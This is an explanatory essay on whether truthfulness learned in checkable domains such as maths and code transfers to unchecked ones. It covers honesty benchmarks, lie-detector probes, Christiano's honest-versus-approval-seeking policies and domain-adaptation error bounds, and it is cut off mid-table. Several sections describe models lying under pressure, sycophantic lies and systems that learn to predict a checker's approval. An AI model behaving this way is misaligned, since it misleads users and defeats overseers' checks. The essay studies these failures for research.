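# When truthfulness learned in one domain should be expected to carry over to others

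## What it means for truthfulness to carry over

A language model learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, which requires a way to tell them apart. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running the code to see whether it works. Developers call training with such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of training methods, points out that this approach applies only where someone can verify an output objectively. Elsewhere, developers fall back on human ratings or on a second model trained to imitate them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei offers the rule of thumb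 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it.

People ask the resulting model all kinds of questions, such as how to handle a tenancy dispute, what a lump on the neck might be or what a business partner's motives are likely to be. Nobody checks these answers, and some of them couldn't be checked. A developer who wants them to be truthful is relying on transfer, hoping that a model that learned to answer truthfully when its answers were checked will continue to do so when they aren't.

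Truthfulness here covers both saying what is true as far as one knows and showing uncertainty where one does not know. Whether it transfers depends a good deal on which of these is meant.

### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

Factual accuracy is how often a model's statements are true, whether or not they match its beliefs. A model that gives 11.4% as the US poverty rate in 2020 is accurate on that point, even if the figure was a lucky guess.

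A model is honest when what it says agrees with what it believes. "Belief" is a contested word for a language model, so researchers replace it with something they can measure, either the answer the model gives when nothing in the conversation pushes it either way or a state they can read inside the network. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use the first measure in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of their 1,500 examples combines a factual proposition, neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt", a scenario that gives the model a reason to state something false. They ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if the matter is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Another language model then identifies what the tested model committed to under pressure. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie and record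 evasions separately.

Suppose the model that answered 11.4% under neutral questioning then plays press officer for a government that promised to get poverty below 5%, and writes that the rate was 4.8%. The model is being dishonest, because it knows the correct rate. A model that believes the Great Wall of China was a mainly symbolic project, and consistently says so, is honest even though it is wrong. In practice, too, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute were more accurate but no more honest.

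The method may count a sincere answer as a lie, because a model's two answers can contradict each other if its beliefs changed between them. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), who label lies in much the same way in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, concede that a role may change what a model believes for as long as it plays the role.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on a number of days and is well calibrated if it rains on roughly 70% of them. A model that knows little law can still be well calibrated about law if it assigns 50% confidence to the answers it gets right half the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) connects calibration to honesty through epistemic honesty,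 the disposition to assert things in proportion to one's justification for them. A model that states guesses and certainties with the same confidence lacks this disposition, even if its guesses are often right.

Researchers use these terms differently. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of whether models can predict their own mistakes, uses "honesty" for the whole family of related properties, including calibration. It also raises the question of how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones and across domains.

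Training a model to be truthful about chemistry can't transfer facts about law, such as the time limit for suing over a broken contract, which the model knows only if it learned them from its reading. It might transfer the habit of recalling what it has learned, stating it, and flagging it when it is shaky, since that habit isn't specific to chemistry. Transfer could therefore be complete in a model that is honest and well calibrated about law but still gets many legal questions wrong. Accuracy on legal questions might also rise a little if the model had been holding back or distorting things it knew, but counting correct answers can't distinguish that improvement from new knowledge.

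### Domains, and what can move between them

In machine-learning theory, *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) defines a domain as a pair ⟨D, f⟩. D is a distribution over inputs, which determines which inputs occur and how often. The labelling function f gives each input its correct label, or a number between 0 and 1 where the label is partly a matter of chance. A model is trained on a source domain ⟨D_S, f_S⟩ and used on a target domain ⟨D_T, f_T⟩. One of the paper's examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. The new user receives different mail, which is a change in D, and may also disagree about what counts as spam, which is a change in f.

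For a classifier of true and false statements, going from chemistry to law changes the input distribution D but not the labelling rule f, because moving a sentence from one exam to another doesn't change whether it is true. Theorists call this covariate shift. Whether a statement is honest, however, can depend on the conversation. "A packaging defect prompted the recall" can be a sincere report in one conversation and a lie in another, so for a detector given only the sentence, the labelling rule can change too. A domain must therefore include the situation as well as the subject. A chemistry question from a neutral examiner and the same question from a user who has just stated a wrong answer belong to different domains.

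Researchers have looked for transfer in three kinds of object:

- a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones, or lies from sincere answers, by reading either the transcript or the model's internal activations;
- a confidence estimate, meaning a number the model attaches to its answer;
- a policy for what to say, which is the model's own behaviour when someone asks it a question.

A method for detecting falsehoods can carry over to a new domain even when the model's truthful behavior does not. For example, a classifier trained on chemistry might detect legal falsehoods in a model's activations while the model keeps asserting them.

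### Christiano's grid

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained why a policy might fail to transfer even in a very capable system. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI that does a job, such as making money for its owner, and also answers questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. The developers teach it to answer by training it on questions that people can answer reliably.

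Two policies would do well in that training. Christiano's "intended" policy is to report what it knows, honestly and to the best of its ability. The "instrumental" policy is to give whatever answer scores well, in effect telling people what they want to hear. The two can give the same answers to the training questions. They diverge on questions where people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, which are the questions the owner needed the AI to answer.

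Christiano saw a case for either outcome. An AI may naturally learn to report honestly if there is a simple way to translate its picture of the world into ordinary language. But the training answers may contain predictable human errors, in which case a policy that reproduces them scores better than an honest one. An AI whose job already requires predicting people can also reuse that machinery to predict their verdicts, while honest reporting may need new machinery.

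*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) puts the worry into mathematical form. In its example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model that learned to recognise correct code and a model that learned to predict the engineer's verdict score the same on these snippets, but they disagree about a snippet with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that if the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that stays optimal under all changes of conditions ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, training can still produce a simulator, as long as the training procedure is indifferent between equally capable agents. That last condition matters because real training does favour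 some solutions over others. The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't establish how likely honesty is.

Christiano's second post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, proposed an experiment to measure the odds that it does. Researchers would start with a model like GPT-3, which had learned to predict both English and French sentences without a large set of translations, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They would divide the knowledge into a few categories, such as grammar, the meanings of words, and tone, then pretend that people can check only grammar, with a textbook, and meanings, with a dictionary. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict the next word. The experiment tests whether the model will report what it has learned.

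| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

When training has selected for truthfulness in every domain but one, it is an open question whether the model will also be truthful in the last one without training in that domain.

Christiano guessed that the experiment would fail without the middle row, which trains models to give plausible answers. This training improves the chances of success and needs no expert. Someone who knows no French can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" does not answer whether the author is angry or sad, and can mark it down. Stricter checks could compare the claimed tone with the sentence's literal meaning, or ask about one construction in several contexts. Models that pass these checks either answer truthfully about tone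 or give very convincing false answers. Since they already have to answer truthfully in the other two columns, doing the same for tone may be the easiest thing to learn.

Bilingual speakers can mark the last cell in the experiment because the developers only pretended to lack them, whereas nobody could mark it in a real deployment. Tone may be harder than grammar, so Christiano preferred to compare models with and without training in the same category. He also suggested other ways to divide the grid: German and Spanish with French held out, school reading levels with college texts held out, and fiction and news with informal dialogue held out.

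This differs from ordinary tests of generalisation because the model already has knowledge of every column. If a model demonstrably uses tone but answers a question about tone wrongly, it has the knowledge, but its ability to report that knowledge has not carried over to the new category.

Models generalise best from thousands of varied cases, but Christiano wanted a grid of only three to five columns because the eventual problem also has few. Its questions fall into four groups: questions people answer quickly, questions they answer with careful thought, questions on which careful people make mistakes that only a very thorough analysis catches, and questions people never get right. The examples within each group can be as varied as one likes, but a model has only the first three groups to learn from and must generalise to the fourth, which is new.

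Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%, and he doubted how much a success would prove. Honest talk about French sentences is common in the text that models learn from, and convincing bluff about them is rare, so the honest policy starts with an advantage that it would lose on questions no human has answered. Games such as Go or StarCraft might make a fairer test. A failure would also be ambiguous, because he did not expect models of GPT-3's generation to fail by telling people what they want to hear, and thought more mundane failures would come first. Fluent answers that reproduced the judges' misconceptions would therefore be much stronger evidence of that problem than garbled answers about tone.

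*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) later introduced an experimental setting for a model that is truthful on the examples people can supervise but not necessarily on others. It also describes a harder possibility, that the model's answers never tracked the truth and its method just happens to give true answers wherever people can check.

### One disposition or many habits

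People who disagree about the last cell also tend to disagree about what a truthful model has learned. One view is that honesty is a single disposition. On this view, training on chemistry strengthens a general tendency to report what the model believes, which shows wherever the model has beliefs. The other view is that honesty is a set of habits, such as giving the textbook answer to a chemistry question, admitting doubt about a diagnosis, and holding firm when a user disputes a sum. Each habit has its own cues, and a situation without those cues triggers none of them.

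Testing a model on a domain that contributed no training data can distinguish the two accounts. New examples from a trained domain cannot, because both accounts predict success there. Suppose a model answers honestly under pressure in 50% of legal cases before any honesty training, and in 90% after training on legal cases. If honesty is one disposition, training on chemistry alone should bring the legal figure close to 90%, and the held-out subject's resemblance to chemistry should matter little. If honesty is a set of habits, the figure should stay near 50%, except where the legal cases resemble the chemistry ones. Adding more training domains would then help mainly by covering more of the cues. Hopkins and colleagues interpret their lie-detector results in the second way, because surface resemblance between two settings predicted transfer better than the kind of lie did.

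Researchers have the same dispute about how models represent truth internally. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property such as truth from a model's activations. Its weights define a direction along which true and false statements separate. Some researchers have argued that one truth direction serves every domain, others that there are several distinct ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both kinds exist, with partly shared directions in between.

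Their argument also implies that one failed transfer between two domains is weak evidence against a general truthful disposition. Suppose the activations contain a general truth signal and a second signal that marks truth only in chemistry. Nothing in the chemistry data distinguishes the two, so a probe trained on that data will probably learn a mixture. When the probe is applied to law, the chemistry signal becomes noise and the probe fails, even though a general direction exists. Training on several domains at once might have found it. Nor does a successful transfer rule out narrow directions, since they can exist alongside the general one. A developer still has good reason to care whether the transfer succeeds, because the result shows what was learned from a given course of training.

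### How researchers score transfer

Classifiers are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A score well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases backwards.

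Hopkins and colleagues report AUROC rather than accuracy because it does not depend on the threshold used to separate "lie" from "honest". With a threshold of 0.5, the detector above gets four of the six cases right. Suppose that in a new domain all its scores are half as large. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.78, but every score falls below 0.5, so the detector labels everything honest and gets three of six right. A good AUROC in a new domain therefore shows that the signal is still present, but not that the detector would work there with its old threshold.

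Expected calibration error is the common score for confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual recipe: sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. In symbols, ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|, where bin m holds n_m of the n answers. Take a model that answers twenty questions in each of two subjects:

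| Stated confidence | Answers per subject | Correct in chemistry | Correct in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 |

In chemistry both gaps are zero, so the error is zero. In law the gaps are 0.30 and 0.10, each with half the weight, so the error is 0.20. The model answered law questions with the same confidence it had in chemistry, although it is less accurate in law.

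Calibration error depends on the number of bins. In Pavlovic's toy example, nine classifications have an error of about 0.10 with five bins and about 0.18 with ten. A low error also doesn't guarantee that confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. If seven of ten pictures show cats, a classifier that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A language model could do the same in law by giving every answer a confidence equal to the share of legal questions it usually gets right. As a detector of correct answers, that confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

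## Bounds on error in a new domain

A researcher can calculate an AUROC or a calibration error for a new domain only with correct answers from that domain. A developer who has none might still want a guarantee such as "this system makes few errors in chemistry, so it will make at most so many in law". Ben-David and colleagues proved the classic guarantee of this kind, which bounds the error in the new domain using the error in the original domain, a measure of how different the two domains look, and the error of the best single rule for both.

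The theorem is about classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, and the paper's examples are spam filters and product reviews. Applying it to truthfulness is an inference, and requires treating a system as a rule that accepts or rejects each statement. A probe or a lie detector is already such a rule, and a chatbot can be treated as one if we consider only which statements it would assert.

### From source error to target error

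Let h be such a rule, with h(x) = 1 if it accepts the statement x and h(x) = 0 if it rejects x. H is the class of rules under consideration, such as all linear probes on a model's activations. The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h mislabels a random source input, and the target error ε_T(h) is the same probability for a random target input. For two rules h and h′, ε_S(h, h′) is the probability that they disagree on a random source input. Measuring this disagreement requires a sample of inputs but not their correct labels.

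One obvious way to measure the distance between two domains is to find the set of inputs whose probability differs most between them and double the difference. Ben-David and colleagues first prove a bound that uses this distance, but drop it for two reasons. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that don't affect any rule in H. For example, a chemistry exam and a law exam with no questions in common are at the maximum distance of 2, however similar the two tasks are.

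The H-divergence considers only those sets of inputs that some rule in H accepts:

d_H(D_S, D_T) = 2 · sup |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|, over all h in H

Here "sup" is the largest value the expression can reach or approach. If some rule in H accepts 80% of chemistry questions and 5% of legal ones, the divergence is at least 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. To estimate the divergence, a researcher pools equal numbers of unlabelled inputs from the two domains and looks for the rule in H that best tells the domains apart. If that rule puts a fraction e of the inputs in the wrong domain, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). The estimate is 0 when the rule does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

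Similar inputs don't help if the two domains need different rules. The second ingredient is therefore the ideal joint hypothesis h∗, the rule in H with the smallest total error on source and target. That total is the joint error, λ = ε_S(h∗) + ε_T(h∗). Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, describe λ as a measure of the capacity to adapt. If λ is large, no rule in H does well in both domains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, classes this as a failure of the shared rule, distinct from a mismatch between source and target representations.

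For truthfulness, λ is small if a single rule in the class separates true statements from false ones in both domains. It can be large if the model never learned one of the subjects, such as law, and so contains no rule that sorts legal statements correctly. It can also be large if the labels conflict between domains, as they can for a lie detector that is given only a sentence and not the conversation around it. Suppose the same sentences make up 10% of both domains, and are always lies in one and always sincere in the other. The detector gives each sentence the same label in both domains, so it is wrong in one of them, and λ is at least 0.10.

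The proof also has to compare rules with each other, so Ben-David and colleagues define a second class, HΔH, the symmetric difference class. Each member marks the inputs on which some pair of rules from H disagree: g(x) = h(x) ⊕ h′(x), where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The HΔH-divergence is the divergence defined above with this class in place of H. The probability that g(x) = 1 is just the probability that h and h′ disagree, so

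½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = sup |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

By their Lemma 3, the rate at which any two rules in H disagree differs between the domains by at most half the HΔH-divergence. The divergence is therefore large if two rules in H agree throughout chemistry but often disagree about law.

The remaining tool is a triangle inequality. If two rules disagree about an input, any third rule must disagree with at least one of them, so ε(f₁, f₂) ≤ ε(f₁, f₃) + ε(f₃, f₂). The bound then takes five steps:

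1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h∗) + ε_T(h, h∗), by the triangle inequality in the target domain.
2. The last term, ε_T(h, h∗), is at most ε_S(h, h∗) + |ε_T(h, h∗) − ε_S(h, h∗)|.
3. By Lemma 3, the absolute difference in step 2 is at most ½ d_HΔH.
4. ε_S(h, h∗) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h∗), by the triangle inequality in the source domain.
5. Adding these up, and writing λ for ε_S(h∗) + ε_T(h∗), gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

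In practice, a researcher has to estimate the divergence from samples, so Theorem 2 adds a term for the estimation error. With m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the term is 4√[(2v log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′], and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexible the class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way.

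| Term | Meaning for truthfulness | What a developer needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Source error, ε_S(h) | How often the system is wrong where people can check it | Checked answers from the source |
| Half the divergence, ½ d_HΔH | How far the disagreement between two rules can change from one domain to the other | Unlabelled questions from both domains |
| Joint error, λ | How badly the best single rule does on the two domains together | Checked answers from both domains |
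| Sampling term | Allowance for a limited number of questions | The number of questions and the flexibility of the class |

The third row is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee without target answers. Ben-David and colleagues concede that a developer with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that finding an upper bound on λ is equivalent to solving the developer's original problem. In practice, people assume λ is small.

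The assumption that one classifier can work in both domains was reasonable for the product reviews on which Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory. A classifier that gives positive weight to words of praise and negative weight to words of complaint should work for reviews of both books and blenders. True statements have no distinctive vocabulary, so for truthfulness the assumption has to rest on something inside the model. It is plausible, though still an assumption, for a model trained on a great deal of text about both chemistry and law.

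### Two rules that agree wherever anyone checks

Even when λ is zero, a system can learn to say what people will approve of, which is the failure Christiano described. Suppose rule A accepts a statement if it is true, and rule B accepts it if a checker would approve it. The checker is right about every question in the source domain, so the two rules agree on all of them. In the target domain the checker is wrong about 30% of questions, and the rules differ on those.

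Rule A makes no errors in either domain, so λ is zero if A is in the class. But A and B agree on every source question and disagree on 30% of target questions, so half the divergence is at least 0.30.

Real systems also make ordinary mistakes. To model these, we add two more rules to the class. One follows A and the other follows B, except that both err on the same 2% of questions in each domain. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the errors in the target domain fall only on questions where A and B agree.

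| Rule | Source error | Target error | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts what is true | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| B: accepts what the checker would approve | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| A with slips | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| B with slips | 2% | 32% | 32% |

With only these four rules in the class, half the divergence is exactly 0.30, the largest change in any pair's rate of disagreement between source and target questions. A system with 2% source error can therefore have a target error of at most 0.02 + 0.30 + 0 = 32%. The system that follows B does get 32% of target questions wrong, but the one that follows A gets only 2% wrong, so the bound is sixteen times too high for it. A valid bound has to cover both systems because no test on source questions could tell them apart.

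A small λ means that the class contains a truthful rule, but training won't necessarily produce it. If a more capable model has learned more law, λ may fall, but the gap between A and B stays the same.

Ying and colleagues found that linear truth probes transferred well between most domains but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lies, which echo what the user appears to believe. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well, which suggests that λ was small for linear probes even where transfer failed.

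### Why the bound is usually empty

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing. For language models, the divergence between the two domains is often large enough on its own to push the bound to 1 or above.

Suppose the source domain is arithmetic and the target is biology. Statements about cell membranes are easy to tell from sums, so almost any useful class of classifiers contains a rule that accepts every biology statement and rejects every arithmetic one. Suppose the class also contains a rule that rejects everything, as the class of linear classifiers with an adjustable threshold does. The rate at which these two rules disagree is 0 on arithmetic and 1 on biology, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is uninformative. If the rule that separates the subjects makes a few mistakes, half the divergence is slightly below 1 and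 the bound is hardly more useful.

Neither of these rules is related to truth, and training on arithmetic would never select either, since both reject every true sum. The bound includes them because the HΔH-divergence covers every pair of rules in the class. A model could be perfectly truthful about both subjects and have the same divergence. A small bound is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary, and a developer can't tell from a bound of 1 whether the model will tell the truth about biology.

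Removing the constant rule wouldn't help much if the class is flexible. The class may still contain one rule that accepts true statements in every domain and another that accepts true statements in arithmetic but false ones in biology. That pair produces the same divergence of 1 between the two domains, and this time both rules fit the arithmetic data perfectly. The second rule would be a strange one for a model to learn, but the theorem doesn't treat strange rules as less likely than natural ones.

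A more flexible class of rules can therefore increase the divergence. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with a source and target whose inputs are mixed together. A linear classifier could not separate the two domains, but a non-linear one did so fairly well, so the divergence was much larger for the richer class. Adding rules to a class can lower λ, because one of the new rules may do well in both domains, but it can never lower the divergence. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, warns that the supremum becomes meaningless when the class is too large, which it describes as common in deep networks.

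*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* presented the first version of the theory and included a measured example. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program on financial news to label each word with its part of speech, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the words: the original features, a random compression of those features, and structural correspondence learning, which uses unlabelled text from both domains to match words used in similar ways.

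| Representation | Source training loss | Divergence (maximum 2) | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a linear classifier could tell the domains apart with about 5% error. Half the divergence of 1.796 is about 0.90, so the later bound would allow errors on nine words in ten even before adding its other terms. The program mislabelled about one in four. The comparison is loose because the theorem covers two-way choices and the program chose from a full set of tags. Structural correspondence learning cut the divergence by almost 90%, but the error fell by less than four percentage points. Most of the differences between financial and biomedical text evidently had little to do with parts of speech.

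The random compression also made the domains look alike, but it destroyed information that the program needed, and the error more than doubled. Developers who train features to hide the domain have to make sure that the features keep this information.

In the later experiment on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues used clothing reviews as the target and other kinds of product as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing on a two-way choice, so the bounds were useless as guarantees. But more distant sources did lead to higher target error. This is some reason to keep the theory, since a developer choosing between source domains could rank them by estimated distance even where it gives no useful upper bound on error.

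The sampling term can be even worse. The review classifiers were linear, with 1,600 features and a VC dimension of 1,601, and each type of product had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling term in Theorem 2 is about 9.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. A neural network's VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and a large language model has billions of them.

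Breitholtz and Johansson calculated several bounds of this type for image classifiers, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Even under conditions chosen to favour the bounds, all of them were vacuous in their standard form. Some became informative after two changes. First, the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the analysis, which reduced the sampling term. Second, they built the tasks so that every kind of target image also appeared in the source, though less often, so they could give the rarer images more weight. This second condition, called overlap, is hard to meet for truthfulness. For example, a source that contains only arithmetic has no questions about cell membranes to give more weight to.

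### What narrower measures gain

Much of the bound's looseness comes from step 3 of the proof. As Jiang and colleagues point out, step 2 contains one specific quantity, the change in disagreement between the system h and the ideal joint rule h∗. Calculating this change requires target labels, because finding h∗ does, so step 3 replaces it with the worst case over all pairs of rules. But the developer knows h, so the disparity discrepancy, a narrower measure that Jiang and colleagues describe, keeps h fixed and takes the worst case over only the other rule.

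*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) turns a similar idea into a practical test. It defines Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′), the increase in disagreement between h and h′ from source to target. If h′ is the true labelling function, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′) exactly, with no λ. The true target labels are unknown, so the method trains a second classifier, the "critic", to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible. The bound on target error is the source error plus the critic's Δ and a sampling term. It is valid if the critic's Δ is at least as large as the true labelling function's.

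An idealised version of the biology example shows how much this can tighten the bound. Suppose a model's activations contain one direction for truth and a separate one for subject, the critics are linear, and half the biology statements are true. Suppose also that the system reads the truth direction correctly in both subjects. The subject classifier and the constant rule no longer matter, since neither is the system under test. The most damaging linear critic agrees with the system in arithmetic but labels every biology statement true, so it disagrees with the system on half of them. Half the HΔH-divergence is still 1 here, whereas the critic's Δ is 0.5. This is an improvement, but guessing on true-or-false questions would also give a 50% error rate.

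The method did better on images. Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 collections of images, covering objects, satellite pictures and medical scans. For classifiers that were not trained to hide the domain, the version that uses the classifier's output scores gave a valid upper bound on the error in about 99% of cases, and the predicted error differed from the true error by an average of 15 percentage points. Four existing methods for predicting target error were closer on average, but their predictions were at least as high as the true error in only 12% to 30% of cases. When the features had been trained to make the domains indistinguishable, the new method's success rate fell to 75%, because such training removes the differences that a critic relies on.

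The guarantee depends on finding a critic that disagrees enough with the model, and the search may miss it. Standard training methods can't directly maximise a count of disagreements, so they maximise a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the substitutes in use, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can be maximised without maximising disagreement, so the resulting ceiling on error can be too low. The paper's own substitute avoids this flaw given unlimited data, and it found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the image tests.

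None of this lowers the ceiling for rules A and B. If the system under test follows A with occasional slips, B can serve as the critic, because it agrees with the system on 98% of source questions and contradicts it on 32% of target questions. The ceiling is still 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.32, or 32%. Holding the system fixed excludes pairs of rules unrelated to it, but not a rival rule that explains the same source answers.

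Rosenfeld and Garg would exclude rival rules that are too complicated. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies low target error, then low target error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. This argument is persuasive for recognizing a dog in an image but less so for truthfulness, because, as Christiano's argument implies, predicting a checker's approval may be no more complicated than reporting the truth.

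### Adding checked answers from the target domain

Suppose a developer can get correct answers to a few target questions, perhaps by paying specialists to spend a day on each. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a weighted average of the errors in the two domains:

ε_α(h) = α ε_T(h) + (1 − α) ε_S(h)

The weight α runs from 0, which ignores the target answers, to 1, which ignores the source. Their Lemma 4 limits how far this average can be from the target error:

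|ε_α(h) − ε_T(h)| ≤ (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ)

The proof subtracts ε_T(h) from the average, which leaves (1 − α)(ε_S(h) − ε_T(h)). By the argument behind Theorem 2, the source and target errors differ by at most ½ d_HΔH + λ. Increasing α therefore reduces the weight on both the divergence and the joint error λ, including the part of λ that nobody could measure in advance.

In the example with the two rules, ½ d_HΔH + λ is 0.30. The error that training minimises can therefore differ from the target error by up to 30 percentage points when α is 0, 15 when α is 0.5, and 3 when α is 0.9. Raising α also affects which system training selects. On source questions alone, the two systems with slips both have an error of 2%. With equal weight on the two domains, the one that follows A still has an error of 2%, but the one that follows B has an error of 17%.

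A few answers can be enough to tell two specific rules apart. A and B differ on 30% of target questions, so a random sample of ten will include at least one such question 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But a flexible class contains far more than two candidate rules, and a small sample can make a bad one look good by luck.

The sampling term in Theorem 3 contains the factor √[α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)], where α is the share of the weight given to target examples and β is the fraction of labelled examples that come from the target. The factor is 1 when every example has equal weight. If target questions are 1% of the examples but carry half the weight, it is about 5. A developer who gives a few checked answers much of the weight therefore gets a measurement that is closer to the right quantity but much noisier.

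The best α depends on the number of source and target answers. In Ben-David and colleagues' approximation, source data stop being useful once the number of target answers reaches v/A², where A is the sum of half the divergence, λ and the sampling allowance. With v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values they chose to resemble the review data, the threshold is about 3,130. Beyond it, using source labels makes the bound worse, however many there are. If A were only 0.30, the threshold would be about 17,800, because source data closer to the target remain useful at larger numbers of target answers. In their tests on reviews, the α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low error.

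Labels from additional source domains can help too. Ben-David and colleagues extend the theory to a weighted mixture of sources, measuring the divergence between the target and the mixture as a whole. Suppose a developer adds a second source in which the checker would be wrong about 20% of questions, but slower methods have established the right answers. If the two sources have equal weight, A and B disagree on 10% of the training questions. The gap between training and target falls from 30 to 20 percentage points, and B makes visible errors in training. Adding a subject in which the checker is always right would neither narrow the gap nor expose B's errors, however different that subject was from the first.

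These gains require the target labels to be correct. If the original checker provides them, they follow rule B, so the system that follows B appears to err on 2% of target questions and the one that follows A on 32%. Giving the target answers more weight then pushes training further towards approval. The questions must also be a random sample of the target. If specialists answer only the questions they find easy, those questions form another source domain, on which A and B may agree again. Where nobody can establish the truth, even slowly, α has to stay at 0 and a developer can only make assumptions about the divergence and λ. Impossibility theorems show that such assumptions are not always enough.

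## Proofs that transfer can fail without checked answers from the new domain

The bound on target error is useful only when the divergence and λ are both small, and it applies to a rule chosen from the source answers alone. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that a learner that also uses unlabelled target questions still needs both conditions, even if the correct label of every input is the same in both domains.

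The learner receives a sample of labeled source inputs and a sample of unlabeled target inputs, and may use any procedure to turn them into a rule that labels inputs 0 or 1. A set of assumptions "suffices" if some learner, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest target error of any rule in the class H, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The same sample sizes must work for every pair of domains that satisfies the assumptions.

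The paper examines three assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ. By the earlier bound, the last two together are enough for transfer, but covariate shift can't replace either of them.

### Twelve points on a line

Twelve points lie on a line, alternating between the domains and starting with a target point. The six source points are labeled 0 and the six target points are labeled 1. H contains the threshold rules, each of which accepts every point to the left of some cut-off and rejects the rest.

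Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so no point has two labels. The divergence is also small. Two threshold rules disagree only on the points between their cut-offs, and any such interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. The rate at which the two rules disagree therefore differs between the domains by at most 1/6, which is half the divergence.

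No threshold does well in both domains, however:

| Points accepted, from the left | Source error | Target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6/6 | 1 |
| First | 0 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| First two | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| First three | 1/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| All twelve | 6/6 | 0 | 1 |

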